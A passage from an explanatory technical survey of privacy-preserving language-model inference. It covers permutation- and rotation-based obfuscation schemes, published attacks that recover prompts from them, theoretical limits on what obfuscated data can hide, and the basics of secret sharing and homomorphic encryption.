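Noise and word replacement change the data but not the model, so stronger privacy usually means worse answers. Some schemes also change the model's weights to cancel the change to the data. The operator then runs an altered model on altered data and still gets the right answer. The security of these schemes depends on whether the operator can work out the secret change.

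### How the changes cancel

The weights (2, 3) and the input (5, 7) from the earlier example give 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. Suppose the device secretly swaps the two input numbers and sends (7, 5), and the operator holds the weights in the same swapped order, (3, 2). The operator computes 3 × 7 + 2 × 5, which is also 31, because each input number is still multiplied by its own weight.

Swapping also works with the nonlinear step, where the additive mask failed. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero treats each number separately. It turns (−11, 4) into (0, 4) and the swapped list (4, −11) into (4, 0), the same result in swapped order. A whole network can therefore run on reordered numbers if the weights of every layer are reordered to match.

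Other changes cancel too. Doubling both inputs and halving both weights gives 10 × 1 + 14 × 1.5 = 31. In general, the device can multiply its data x by a matrix P, a grid of numbers that mixes the entries of a list. If someone has multiplied the weights W by the inverse matrix, which undoes the mixing, the result is unchanged:

(xP)(P⁻¹W) = xW

The nonlinear step restricts which transformations the device can use. Suppose the device mixes (−11, 4) by adding the second number to the first, which gives (−7, 4). Replacing negatives with zero gives (0, 4), and undoing the mixing gives (−4, 4) instead of the correct (0, 4). Designers therefore mostly use reordering and positive scaling at these steps.

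The swap in the example also has a weakness, because an operator that knows the original weights were (2, 3) and now holds (3, 2) can recognize it. With an open model, the operator can make this comparison for every weight in the network.

### Shuffled hidden states in STIP and PermLLM

*Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (STIP, 2023) applies reordering to language models. The model's developer reorders the weights and gives them to a separate company that runs the servers. The user's device looks up the prompt's embeddings, reorders the numbers in each one by a matching secret rule, and puts the server's output back in order. The server does no extra work, but the device must exchange a message with it for every token of the reply. STIP assumes that the server never sees the original weights. Because the weights of open models are public, *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) concludes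 that STIP's security "collapses for open-source models".

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shuffles numbers only where encrypted computation is slow. For the weighted sums, the user and the model's provider each hold a random-looking part of every number, such as 12 and −7 for the number 5. Applying a nonlinear function to these parts takes a lot of communication, so PermLLM reveals the real numbers in shuffled order to the user's computer, which applies the function. The two sides then split the results again. With ChatGLM-6B, a model of about six billion parameters, this took about three seconds per token over a realistic long-distance connection. Earlier encrypted methods needed several minutes and gigabytes of traffic per token.

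Zheng and colleagues accept that shuffling exposes the values and hides only their order. They still consider it safe in practice because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, with an "almost infinite number of possible permutations". Pal, Choi and colleagues, in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, calculate that 1,000 numbers have about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, far more than the roughly 10⁸² atoms in the universe.

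### Sorting a shuffled list

An attacker that can recognise a list without restoring its order doesn't need to try these orders. In an example from Pal and colleagues, the attacker sees the hidden state (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) shuffled as (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Sorting either list from smallest to largest gives (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses this to recover prompts. Like SIPIT, the attack finds one token at a time by matching hidden states. If the scheme has shuffled the numbers inside each hidden state, the attacker sorts the numbers in both the observed state and the candidate state before comparing them. Shuffling the positions of the tokens doesn't help much either, because exactly one hidden state depends on the first token alone, exactly one depends on the first two, and so on.

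In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the same researchers tested this on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens with two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They shuffled both the numbers and the positions. The attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the prompts without error, depending on the model and layer. It used the model's own predictions to find likely next tokens, so it tried about 100 candidates per token instead of half the vocabulary. Recovering an unshuffled 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes. Hidden states never matched exactly because of rounding differences between machines, but the right token was almost always clearly the closest.

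STIP and a later scheme called Centaur also rely on a theorem that, on average, a shuffled hidden state is no more strongly correlated with the input than a single random weighted sum of the input would be. This does not rule out recovering the input, because the attacker only has to tell which token from a fixed list produced that one number. With the toy embeddings from the previous section and the weights (2, 3), "cold" gives 11, "flu" gives 7 and "rent" gives 10, so an operator who sees a 7 knows that the word was "flu". Both papers overlook this when they infer that nobody could reconstruct the input, on the grounds that reconstructing thousands of numbers from one seems hopeless.

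According to Thomas and colleagues, STIP's secret weights don't prevent the attack, because the server can run its candidates through the reordered model, which it has to hold. It lacks only the embedding table, but many models reuse that table in their last layer, which the server holds. For other models, the server can collect embeddings from users' requests over time.

The result matters less for PermLLM's users than Thomas and colleagues suggest, because in the published design the shuffled numbers go to the user's own computer, which already has the prompt. The attack would expose the prompt if another company took over that part of the work. Still, the attack refutes the general argument that shuffled hidden states are safe to reveal because there are so many possible orders.

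Thomas and colleagues propose Cascade, which divides the positions in the prompt among several servers so that none receives the whole sequence. As with PrivDFS, the user must trust the servers not to pool what they hold.

### AloePri's transformation of the whole model

AloePri is the covariant obfuscation scheme that Huang and colleagues couldn't test with DeepInvert. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it at Nanjing University and the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and describe it in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*. The client, typically a company such as a bank or hospital, secretly renumbers the vocabulary so that every token gets a new meaning. "Flu" might become "rent". The client translates its prompt token by token and sends the resulting nonsense. The model replies in the same code, and the client translates the reply back. This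 hides the reply as well as the prompt, unlike most obfuscation schemes for text.

The client rearranges the embedding table and the last layer to match the code, so that the operator's copy of the model can process the encoded input. To stop the operator from matching the rearranged rows against the public ones, the client adds random noise to both sets of rows and multiplies weights throughout the model by secret matrices that cancel between layers. It also shuffles the attention heads, the parallel units that mix information between tokens.

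Lin and colleagues require the altered model to satisfy a commutation condition. Let f be the original model, θ its weights and x the prompt. The marks in f′, x′ and θ′ indicate the altered versions, and T is the change to the answer. The condition is:

average distance between f′(x′, θ′) and T(f(x, θ)) ≤ e

Under this condition, running the altered model on the altered prompt gives nearly the same result as running the original model on the original prompt and then altering the answer. The swap of (5, 7) meets the condition with e = 0, and T changes nothing in that case. AloePri needs a larger e because the added noise doesn't cancel.

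The condition lets designers treat each part of a model separately. If one part has an error of at most e₁, and the next part magnifies incoming errors by a factor of at most M and adds its own error of at most e₂, the combined error is at most M × e₁ + e₂. For example, if M = 2 and each part's own error is at most 0.1, the combined error is at most 0.3. This limit can grow quickly over dozens of layers, so only tests can show whether the answers stay good.

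### How well AloePri resisted attacks

Lin and colleagues ran AloePri on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters. They report accuracy losses of 0% to 3.5% on five standard tests. The biggest fall, from 83.8 to 81.0, was on questions about everyday physics, while the programming score rose slightly. Each token took 19.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.1 without AloePri.

They also report that attacks recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens from this model. The table shows results for seven models against an attack that compares public and altered weights and uses sorting to get past the shuffles.

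| Model | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 671B | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-MoE 30B | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 10.1% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 25.1% | 1.6% |

So the figure of under 5% doesn't hold for AloePri in general. But 25% is much less than what the attacks in the previous section recovered from most obfuscated text, and this attack rarely recovered names, addresses or phone numbers. The protection depends heavily on the noise. When the researchers halved the noise on the embedding table of another model, the same attack recovered more than 30% of the tokens.

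Three of the five attacks on Qwen2.5 14B recovered nothing. This may reflect the limits of the attacks more than the strength of AloePri, since an attack designed for ordinary hidden states can fail just because the numbers are in an unfamiliar form. DRAG failed against DISCO in the same way until its designers adapted it.

The researchers also added AloePri's protections one by one. With noise alone, an attack recovered 40% of the tokens from hidden states and 87% from attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on each of the others. Adding the secret matrices cut recovery from hidden states to 0.8% but didn't affect the attention scores. Recovery from attention scores fell to zero only after the researchers also shuffled the attention heads and some blocks of numbers inside them. The attention scores therefore depend on shuffling for protection, and the results of Thomas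 and colleagues are a reason to test it with an attack that ignores order.

AloePri's renumbering of tokens is a substitution cipher. Lin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break it by counting tokens in Chinese medical questions. An attacker who had other questions from the same collection placed the right token among its 100 best guesses 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for an attacker who had only general web text.

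An operator that knows some of the text would have a much easier task. If a client asks for a summary of a public web page, the operator may be able to match the page to the coded prompt and learn the code for each word on the page. The operator could then read those words in the client's other messages until the client changed the code, which requires preparing the model again.

Lin and colleagues also prove a limit based on a variant of differential privacy. It covers a client that first replaces some tokens at random, with a privacy limit of ε₁, and then applies AloePri. Over the range that matters in practice, the combined limit is:

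ε = ε₁ − ε₁² / (4(n − 1)ε₂)

Here n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and ε₂ grows as the noise weakens relative to the patterns in the model's tables. With 100,000 tokens and noise as large as the typical spread of the tables' values, ε₂ is at least about a million. If ε₁ is 10, altering the model therefore improves the limit by less than a billionth. The proof is compatible with AloePri being private, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the attack tests.

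### Preparing the model

AloePri requires the client to have the original weights, because the client alters them and uploads the result. Altering them took about nine minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model and eight hours for a 671-billion-parameter one, on a machine with 96 processor cores. This works for open models, but a company with a secret model would have to give its weights to the client. Lin and colleagues suggest that protected hardware or homomorphic encryption could let a client alter weights it can't read.

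Each client with its own code also needs its own copy of the model on the operator's machines, about 671 GB of weights for the largest model. This could suit a hospital group that rents dedicated servers, but it makes little sense for someone who occasionally asks a question from a phone.

Lin and colleagues say they aim for adjustable protection against "constrained attackers", not security against the strongest possible ones. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the team appears to have published a test of AloePri. The closest evidence concerns ArrowCloak, a scheme that hides the weights of a privately adapted model from the owner of the machine it runs on. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that finds ArrowCloak's secret shuffle by comparing the disguised weights with the public model they came from. AloePri disguises its weights differently, but it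 also gives the operator an altered copy of a public model, so outside testers would probably begin with the same comparison.

### Shuffles that look the same

Some schemes also use shuffling to protect a server's cache of intermediate results, which large services often move to other storage or share between requests. Someone who can read an unprotected cache can recover the prompt, because the first layer's cached values depend only on the tokens and the model's weights.

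KV-Cloak disguises the cache in blocks, usually of 16 tokens. It uses secret transformations that stay the same across requests, adds a secret marker to one row of each block, and shuffles the rows of every block afresh. The KV-Cloak paper, like the PermLLM paper, supports its claim of security with the number of possible shuffles. A block of b rows can be shuffled in b! = b × (b − 1) × … × 1 ways, which is about 21 trillion for 16 rows.

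Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, argue that the number of possible shuffles measures security only if the shuffles look different to the attacker. Four rows have 24 possible orders, but if the rows are identical, every order looks the same. KV-Cloak's marker makes one row stand out, and that row can be in any of four places, so the attacker sees four versions instead of 24. For 16 identical rows, there are 16 versions instead of 21 trillion.

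An attacker can submit a prompt that repeats a single token, so that the fresh shuffle hides almost nothing. The attacker can then recover the secrets that KV-Cloak reuses from the differences between the few remaining versions, and use those secrets to remove the disguise from other people's blocks.

Yi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real prompts from WildChat and recovered all the tokens in every complete block, though not their order within the block. The abstract reports nine models and eleven configurations, but the detailed results cover eleven models and thirteen configurations. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw on 17 November 2026.

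Putting the tokens back in order was harder. On 602 of the prompts, a language model placed 28.6% of the tokens correctly and restored only one prompt in full. The rebuilt texts scored 0.947 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the originals, but putting the tokens of each block in random order already scored 0.817.

More worryingly, an attacker often doesn't need the tokens' order. In 100 invented requests, the researchers gave the attacker the surrounding text and 100 candidates for a hidden password, card number or similar detail. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker picked the right candidate 97.5% of the time.

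For the attack to work, the attacker must know the model's public weights, be able to send its own prompts, and have access to the stored cache. KV-Cloak must also process the attacker's prompts and the victim's with the same secrets. An operator could meet all these conditions, but Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services reuse secrets in this way.

When the researchers replaced the secrets, an attacker relying on the old ones recovered only 0.4% of the tokens. Repeating the attack under the new secrets restored recovery to 100%. Changing secrets periodically therefore limits how many messages one successful attack exposes, but an operator that can keep sending prompts can repeat the attack. Giving each user separate secrets would help more, as long as the attacker can't submit prompts under them.

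The researchers found the same reduction to b versions in PermLLM, after sorting each row, and in the code that Thomas and colleagues published for a position-shuffling defence. They did not recover prompts from either, and an attacker would still have to find a way to use the reduction against each design.

Stored caches don't have to rely on shuffling, since the processor isn't computing on them. Yi and colleagues built a replacement, VeilKV, that uses ordinary encryption. VeilKV took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache, depending on prompt length, compared with about 33 milliseconds for KV-Cloak. A trusted component still has to decrypt the cache before the model can use it, so VeilKV protects data at rest but not data in use.

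### Rotations instead of shuffles

Sorting works against a shuffle because shuffling doesn't change the numbers, but a rotation does. Turning the point (5, 7) by a quarter circle gives (−7, 5), and turning the weights (2, 3) the same way gives (−3, 2). The weighted sum is (−7) × (−3) + 5 × 2 = 31, the same as before the rotation. A device can choose any angle, and for longer lists there are far more ways to rotate.

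In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) build a language model, ConjFormer, on this idea. It is orthogonally equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way and changes nothing else. The client adapts an open model to its own data, rotates the weights and uploads them, keeping the embedding table and the last layer private. For each token, the client sends a rotated embedding, rotates the server's output back and works out the next token locally.

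Standard models need one change for this, because their normalisation step scales each position in a list differently. ConjFormer scales all positions by the same amount. Inside the layers that contain a nonlinear function, it uses shuffling instead. The altered models were at most 2% worse at predicting text after training from scratch, and at most 0.4% worse after adaptation to medical abstracts.

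The tests covered GPT-2 models of three sizes and Llama 3.2 1B. Without rotation, an attacker who matched embeddings against the public table had the right token among its ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. With rotation, the rate was at most 1.3% for the strongest attacks tested, which estimated the rotation by comparing the uploaded weights with the public ones.

This defence depends on adapting the model because a rotation leaves the length of a list unchanged. For example, (5, 7) and (−7, 5) both have a squared length of 74. If the client used the public embedding table, an operator could identify almost every token from its length alone. The client therefore has to change the table, and the researchers trained with large steps to move the weights far enough from the public ones. Lighter adaptation would give less protection.

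The server can also see the distances between embeddings, the attention scores and any repeated tokens. Yukhimchuk and colleagues state that ConjFormer has no cryptographic guarantee, and warn that an operator could mount stronger attacks if the client reuses its key or the operator knows some of the text. In two dimensions, an operator that knows one embedding both before and after the rotation can find the angle. With more dimensions, the operator needs more known embeddings. The client's private table makes these harder to obtain, but every message sent under the same key could reveal more of them.

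## Theoretical limits on what obfuscated data can hide

Most of the evidence about obfuscation so far comes from attacks people have tried. A proof can also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, if its assumptions hold. Some proofs show that data can't both stay useful and reveal nothing, while others set a lower bound on an attacker's error.

### How little a task needs

To sort a photograph into one of ten classes, the cloud needs only enough information to determine the class. Ten equally likely classes carry log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, while a CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) explains that sending the predicted label is the best possible compression for a single task like this. It would also hide everything else in the picture. But the device would have to run the whole classifier to find the label,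 so it would have no reason to contact the cloud.

Dubois and colleagues also work out the minimum number of bits the device must send for a set of tasks whose answers ignore the same features of the input. If the input is 1,000 coin flips and no task depends on their order, the device can send the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits instead of 1,000. Their image compressor made files more than 1,000 times smaller than JPEGs on ImageNet, a large photo collection, without lowering classification accuracy.

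A small file can still reveal private information. According to the same paper, a detailed caption of about 1 kB is usually enough to classify a photograph of about 1 MB, and such a caption can easily mention a rash or a hospital bed.

Open-ended requests need far more of the input. A model needs nearly every word of a letter to translate it, but it can answer a question about drug interactions just as well without the patient's name. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) finds that how much sensitive details matter to the answer depends heavily on context, so no fixed rule for removing them will suit every request.

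### What the answer gives away

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. If an ordinary model computes a readable answer from obfuscated data, the obfuscated data must reveal at least as much about the user as the answer does, because the operator can compute the answer from the data. Noorbakhsh and colleagues apply this to split inference, concluding that the transmitted data can't carry more information about the next word than about the prompt.

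Some schemes use a gap in the inequality, which arises when reading the answer requires a secret as well as the transmitted data. AloePri's model, for example, returns an encoded answer that can be read only with the client's secret. The operator has only the transmitted data, and the inequality doesn't imply that this data reveals the answer.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove that a fixed, reversible change to a hidden state removes no information. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that plain hidden states almost always identify the prompt, so reversibly disguised ones do too. In one test, a defence of this kind cut the accuracy of the attacker it had trained against to about 50%, but a new attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens. Leroux and colleagues' test of their image obfuscator could not rule out this weakness.

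Their own defence squeezes each hidden state through a shorter list of 256 to 1,024 numbers, which does destroy information. They prove a cap on any attacker's chance of recovering the whole prompt:

chance of exact recovery ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(number of possible prompts)

Here I is the number of bits the transmitted data reveals about the prompt. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 339 bits to specify, so if the data reveals 100 bits, the cap is 101 / 339, or 30%.

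However, the formula only works if every sequence of tokens is equally likely, and most sequences are gibberish. Suppose the operator knows that the user sent one of 1,000 standard letters. Ten bits are then enough to identify the letter, yet the formula would put the chance of doing so at 3%. The short list doesn't give much of a guarantee either, because identifying a token takes only 17 bits, and 256 numbers can carry 256 bits even if each holds only one. The measured protection must therefore come from the training, and the evidence for it is again a set of attacks.

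### InstaHide and its break

*InstaHide* (2020) proposed a way for several parties to train an image classifier together without showing each other their pictures. Although the method is for training, the device encodes its data before sending it, as in obfuscated inference. Each encoding blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights that add up to 1. The device then flips the sign of each pixel at random, so it sends a blended value of 0.36 as either 0.36 or −0.36. The designers reported that their own attacks had failed, and they published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images.

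Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images from their encodings in under an hour. They first took the absolute value of each pixel, which undid most of the sign flipping. They then trained a neural network on encodings they had made themselves to judge whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time, which was accurate enough to group the encodings by original image.

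Each private image appeared in about 100 encodings, so averaging the encodings that shared an image largely cancelled the other images mixed into them. Solving for all the images at once sharpened the result. InstaHide also blends the labels with the same weights as the images, so the attackers could read most of the weights from the labels.

Blending in more images didn't help InstaHide. Sending each picture only once, as a phone asking for a classification might, helped only a little. A separate attack on blends of four images rebuilt pictures almost perfectly from a single encoding, though it occasionally failed. The attacker needs the collection of public images for this.

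### What no useful encoding can do

Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to every scheme for training on encoded data. They define privacy by a guessing game. The attacker picks a yes-or-no labelling rule and a set of examples, including two, x₀ and x₁, with the same label. A challenger secretly chooses one of the two at random, adds it to the remaining examples, and gives the attacker an encoded version of the whole set. The attacker then guesses which of the two it contains. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct guess minus ½.

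The theorem takes two labelling rules that each give "yes" for half of all examples, where neither rule is the same as the other or its exact opposite. It assumes that training on n encoded examples gives at least 51% accuracy on ordinary data, both for one of these rules and for that rule's opposite, except with probability δ. Then some attacker, who needs about as much computing time as the training itself, has an advantage of at least:

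(0.99 − 2δ) / 3n

With 100 examples and δ near zero, this attacker guesses right about 50.3% of the time. Cryptographers would call that a break, because they want the advantage over random guessing to be too small to matter in practice, but a user might reasonably not care about a 0.3-point advantage.

A stronger result covers a game in which the attacker sees a single encoding of x₀ or x₁, and the same encodings have to work for many different labelling rules. Carlini and colleagues call a collection of rules rich if, for any fixed list of yes-or-no answers, one per rule, at least 99% of examples contradict the list on at least a share γ of the rules. If models trained on the encodings can label new encodings with an error rate of at most ε, the attacker's advantage is at least 0.99 − ε/γ. This figure must use a scale on which certainty counts as 1, because an advantage of p − ½ can't exceed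 0.5. The attacker trains a model for each rule and combines the models' answers to identify the example.

If the game has only one rule, an encoding can win by replacing each image with its correct label. Carlini and colleagues prove that this is close to the only way to win, because either an attacker can tell encodings apart or someone could extract an almost perfect classifier from the scheme. The 3.3 bits raised the same problem, since a device can hide everything except the answer only if it can already find the answer.

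These theorems do not rule out protection against reconstruction, which the paper defines separately as finding something within a set distance of an original. A scheme could fail the guessing game and still keep anyone from rebuilding a face. The theorems are also about training, but a prompt sent to a general-purpose language model is probably closer to the rich case than to the single rule, because the same obfuscated text has to support whatever the user asks about it.

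Obfuscated data also has to support whatever the operator asks. Carlini and colleagues note that anyone who receives encoded training data can combine it with their own data and train as many models as they like. Similarly, an operator holding an obfuscated prompt could add "list every illness mentioned above" and run the model again.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, prove that when a device randomises a prompt word by word, a weighted sum of leaked information and lost usefulness can't fall below a certain constant. The theorem gives no value for the constant, so a designer can't use this trade-off to work out how much accuracy would be lost at a given level of privacy. Its measure of leakage is also odd, because it averages the attacker's errors over the prompt before taking their size, so an attacker who recovered every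 word but in the wrong order would get a perfect score.

### Floors under the attacker's error

Other researchers ask only that no attacker can rebuild the input accurately. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, prove a limit of this kind for devices that add random noise to what they send. Fisher information measures how strongly the transmitted data responds to a small change in the input, compared with the noise. If F is its average per input number, then for any attacker:

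average squared error ≥ 1 / (F + P)

P represents prior knowledge, or how precisely the attacker can estimate the input before seeing the message. Suppose the device sends one number with noise of size 1, so F is 1. The attacker knows that such numbers typically lie within 0.5 of a known average, so P is 1 / 0.5² = 4. The floor on the attacker's error is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Always guessing the average would give an error of 0.25, so the message helps the attacker only slightly.

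An older version of the bound leaves out P and would put the floor at 1 in this example, although an attacker who ignores the message gets 0.25. That version holds only for unbiased attackers, whose guesses are right on average, but real attackers use what they know about faces or English, which can bias their guesses. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, consider only unbiased attackers, for simplicity.

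Including P creates a different problem because its true value for photographs is unknown. Maeng and colleagues estimated it from samples, but an estimate that is too low gives a false guarantee. In one CIFAR-10 test, an attack's error was below the supposed minimum.

The table shows how much accuracy a CIFAR-10 classifier lost with the protection, compared with 92.70% without it. The columns give 1/F, the lower bound on an unbiased attacker's error, so a higher number means more noise.

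| Layers run on the device | Accuracy, 1/F = 10 | Accuracy, 1/F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 74.44% | 57.97% |
| Up to block 4 | 91.35% | 84.27% |
| Up to block 6 | 92.35% | 87.58% |

This is a good tradeoff for a device that can run several blocks. But neither squared error nor mutual information gives more weight to a face than to the wallpaper behind it. The bound is also an average over all inputs, so an unusual photograph may be more exposed than the bound indicates.

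The researchers also tried to recover the film review "it's a charming and often affecting journey" from a small language model's hidden states. When 1/F was 1, the attack returned "charming" and "often affecting journey" among nonsense words. When 1/F was 10, it returned gibberish.

*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) tightens the floor by treating each direction of the data separately. Suppose a device sends the first pixel of a two-pixel picture almost exactly (F = 100) and drops the second (F = 0), with P = 1 for both. The earlier bound averages F to 50 and gives a floor of 1 / 51, about 0.02. Calculated separately, the floors are 1 / 101 and 1, which average 0.505. This is more accurate because the attacker can only guess the second pixel. The improved bound also works for devices that add no noise, provided they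 consistently discard part of the input.

In tests on small images, no attack got below the new lower bound on an attacker's error, although the bound was loose for deeper networks. Hwang and colleagues warn against treating the bound as an absolute measure of privacy. On pictures of handwritten digits, for example, an attacker can get a low error by drawing white squiggles on a black background, without learning anything about the digit. They suggest comparing the bound with the one for an attacker who sees no message.

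The PAC privacy framework limits the chance that an attacker succeeds, under any chosen definition of success, such as recovering a particular attribute. Like the Fisher bounds, it relies on assumptions about how the data is generated, as *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) explains. According to Hwang and colleagues, nobody has evaluated the framework's reconstruction bounds against realistic attacks.

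### Sending the same data many times

All these floors drop when the device sends the same data again with fresh noise. If it sends one number 100 times, each time with independent noise of size 1, the operator can average the messages so that the errors partly cancel and the noise shrinks to 1 / √100 = 0.1. In the Fisher bound, 100 messages multiply F by 100, so the floor in the one-number example falls from 0.2 to 1 / 104, or about 0.01.

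For text, averaging can turn a doubtful guess at a word into a near-certain one. In the earlier toy embedding table, "cold" is (1, 3) and "flu" is (2, 1), which are 2.24 apart. With noise of size 1 added to each number, a message that started as "cold" lands closer to "flu" about 13% of the time. The average of 100 such messages practically never does.

Reusing earlier noise or word replacements works only for identical data. It doesn't help with two photographs of the same face, or with a camera that sends nearly identical frames all day.

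In differential privacy, the epsilons of independent outputs add up. The limit of e^ε applies to a single output, and for two it becomes e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). One message with an epsilon of 0.1 allows a ratio of about 1.1, but a hundred such messages have a total epsilon of 10, which guarantees very little privacy. A device can set a maximum total in advance and stop sending when it reaches it. Simple addition gives the worst case, and more precise accounting gives lower totals for many small epsilons if the user accepts a tiny chance that the limit fails.

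Epsilons also add up across the words in a message. If a device replaces each of 100 words independently at an epsilon of 2, the combined epsilon for two prompts that differ in every word is 200, which is too high to meaningfully limit how well an attacker can tell them apart.

Differential privacy also reduces accuracy a lot, because it has to cover the worst possible pair of inputs. Maeng and colleagues compared it with noise set by Fisher information, using the same floor of 0.01 on an unbiased attacker's reconstruction error. The image classifier's accuracy was 87.52% with Fisher information and 33% with differential privacy. The comparison is a little unfair, since it ignores differential privacy's protection against anything other than reconstruction.

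### What encryption promises instead

Encryption is designed to pass the guessing game that useful encodings fail. Even if the operator chooses two prompts of the same length, it can't do noticeably better than chance at guessing which one the device encrypted. The ciphertext therefore reveals nothing but the prompt's length. The device uses fresh randomness each time, so even a hundred encryptions of the same prompt together give the operator only a negligible advantage.

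Homomorphic encryption is consistent with the data-processing inequality because its output is encrypted too. An operator could still add a request to list every illness mentioned in the prompt, but it couldn't read the reply. This protection holds only against attackers with limited computing power, and the proofs behind it assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

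## Proofs and benchmarks for computing on encrypted data

The two main ways to compute on data without reading it are secure multiparty computation, which several parties carry out together, and homomorphic encryption, which needs only one server. Both handle weighted sums fairly well. Most of their overhead comes from the nonlinear steps, where the additive mask in the first section failed.

### Splitting a number between two servers

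Many multiparty protocols use additive secret sharing, which splits every number into random-looking parts called shares. The servers do arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so results wrap around. Modulo 16, the number after 15 is 0. To share the number 5, the device picks a random number from 0 to 15, say 12, and sends it to one server. It sends 9 to the other, because 12 + 9 = 21, which wraps around to 5.

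Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. The server holding 12 can't rule out any value from 0 to 15 for the other share, and each value gives a different secret, so more computing power wouldn't help.

To multiply the secret by a public weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share, without communicating with the other. One gets 36, which wraps to 4, and the other gets 27, which wraps to 11. The device adds 4 and 11 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5. Real systems use a much larger modulus, such as 2⁶⁴, so that results don't wrap around by accident.

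If the weight is secret too, the servers have to multiply two shared numbers, which takes communication. Mann, Weinert and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, describe the usual method. The servers start with shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a × b. Suppose the input x is 5, the weight w is 3, a is 4 and b is 6, so c is 24, which wraps to 8. The servers reveal only x − a = 1 and w − b = −3, which wraps to 13. These differences give nothing away, because a and b are random. Each server can then compute its share of the product from this formula:

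xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)

Here the sum is 8 + 6 + 52 + 13 = 79, which wraps to 15. The servers can use each set of three numbers only once, because if they used the same a for two inputs, the revealed differences would show how far apart the inputs were. Systems often prepare these random numbers before the prompt arrives, and some papers leave this preparation out of their timings.

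### Homomorphic encryption and its noise

A toy scheme shows how one server can work on ciphertext alone. The device chooses a secret number, 10,007. To encrypt a number below 100, it adds a small random multiple of 100 and a large random multiple of 10,007. The input (5, 7) might become:

5 + 2 × 100 + 31 × 10,007 = 310,422

7 + 1 × 100 + 46 × 10,007 = 460,429

The server applies the weights (2, 3) and gets 2 × 310,422 + 3 × 460,429 = 2,002,131. The device divides this by 10,007 and keeps the remainder, 731. The last two digits are 31, the right answer.

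The added hundreds are called noise, and the scheme isn't safe without them. If they were left out, an operator that knew one message was a 5 could subtract 5 from the encrypted value and get an exact multiple of 10,007. From two such multiples, it could find the secret number as their common divisor.

Noise grows with every operation. The weighted sum raised it from 2 and 1 hundreds to 7 hundreds, and multiplying the two ciphertexts makes it grow much faster. The remainder should be 205 × 107 = 21,935, which ends in the correct product, 35. But 21,935 is larger than the secret number, 10,007, so the device gets a remainder of 1,921 and reads the answer as 21. A larger secret number would leave room for this multiplication, but each further multiplication needs more room, and larger ciphertexts are slower to compute on. Real schemes use long lists of numbers instead of single ones, because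 anyone could break the toy version quickly, but their noise grows in a similar way.

In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry introduced bootstrapping, a technique that removes the limit. The server receives an encrypted copy of the secret key. When a ciphertext gets too noisy, the server uses this copy to run the decryption procedure on it entirely under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number, with a fixed amount of noise that comes from the procedure itself. The server sees neither the number nor the key. Bootstrapping is slow, so some systems avoid it by choosing settings that allow a known number of multiplications.

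### Why nonlinear functions cost the most

The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is easy to compute on ordinary data, but servers can't apply it to their shares separately. Modulo 16, the numbers 8 to 15 usually stand for −8 to −1, so the shares 12 and 9 of the number 5 stand for −4 and −7. If each server applied the function to its own share, both shares would become zero, and the device would get 0 instead of 5. The sign depends on both shares, so the servers have to compute it together.

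A garbled circuit is one way to compute on encrypted data. One party writes the calculation as a network of logic gates and encrypts each gate's table of results. The other party evaluates the encrypted gates without learning the values that pass through them. In the most compact version that Mann and colleagues describe, each AND gate takes 1.5κ + 5 bits of traffic, where κ is the security level, so a gate takes 197 bits at the usual level of 128. Adding the parties' two 32-bit shares of a number to find its sign takes about 31 AND gates, and setting a negative result to zero takes 32 more. This means the parties exchange at least 1.5 kB to process one four-byte number, and a language model has thousands of such numbers in every layer. Other protocols send less data but need more rounds of messages, which makes them slow over long distances.

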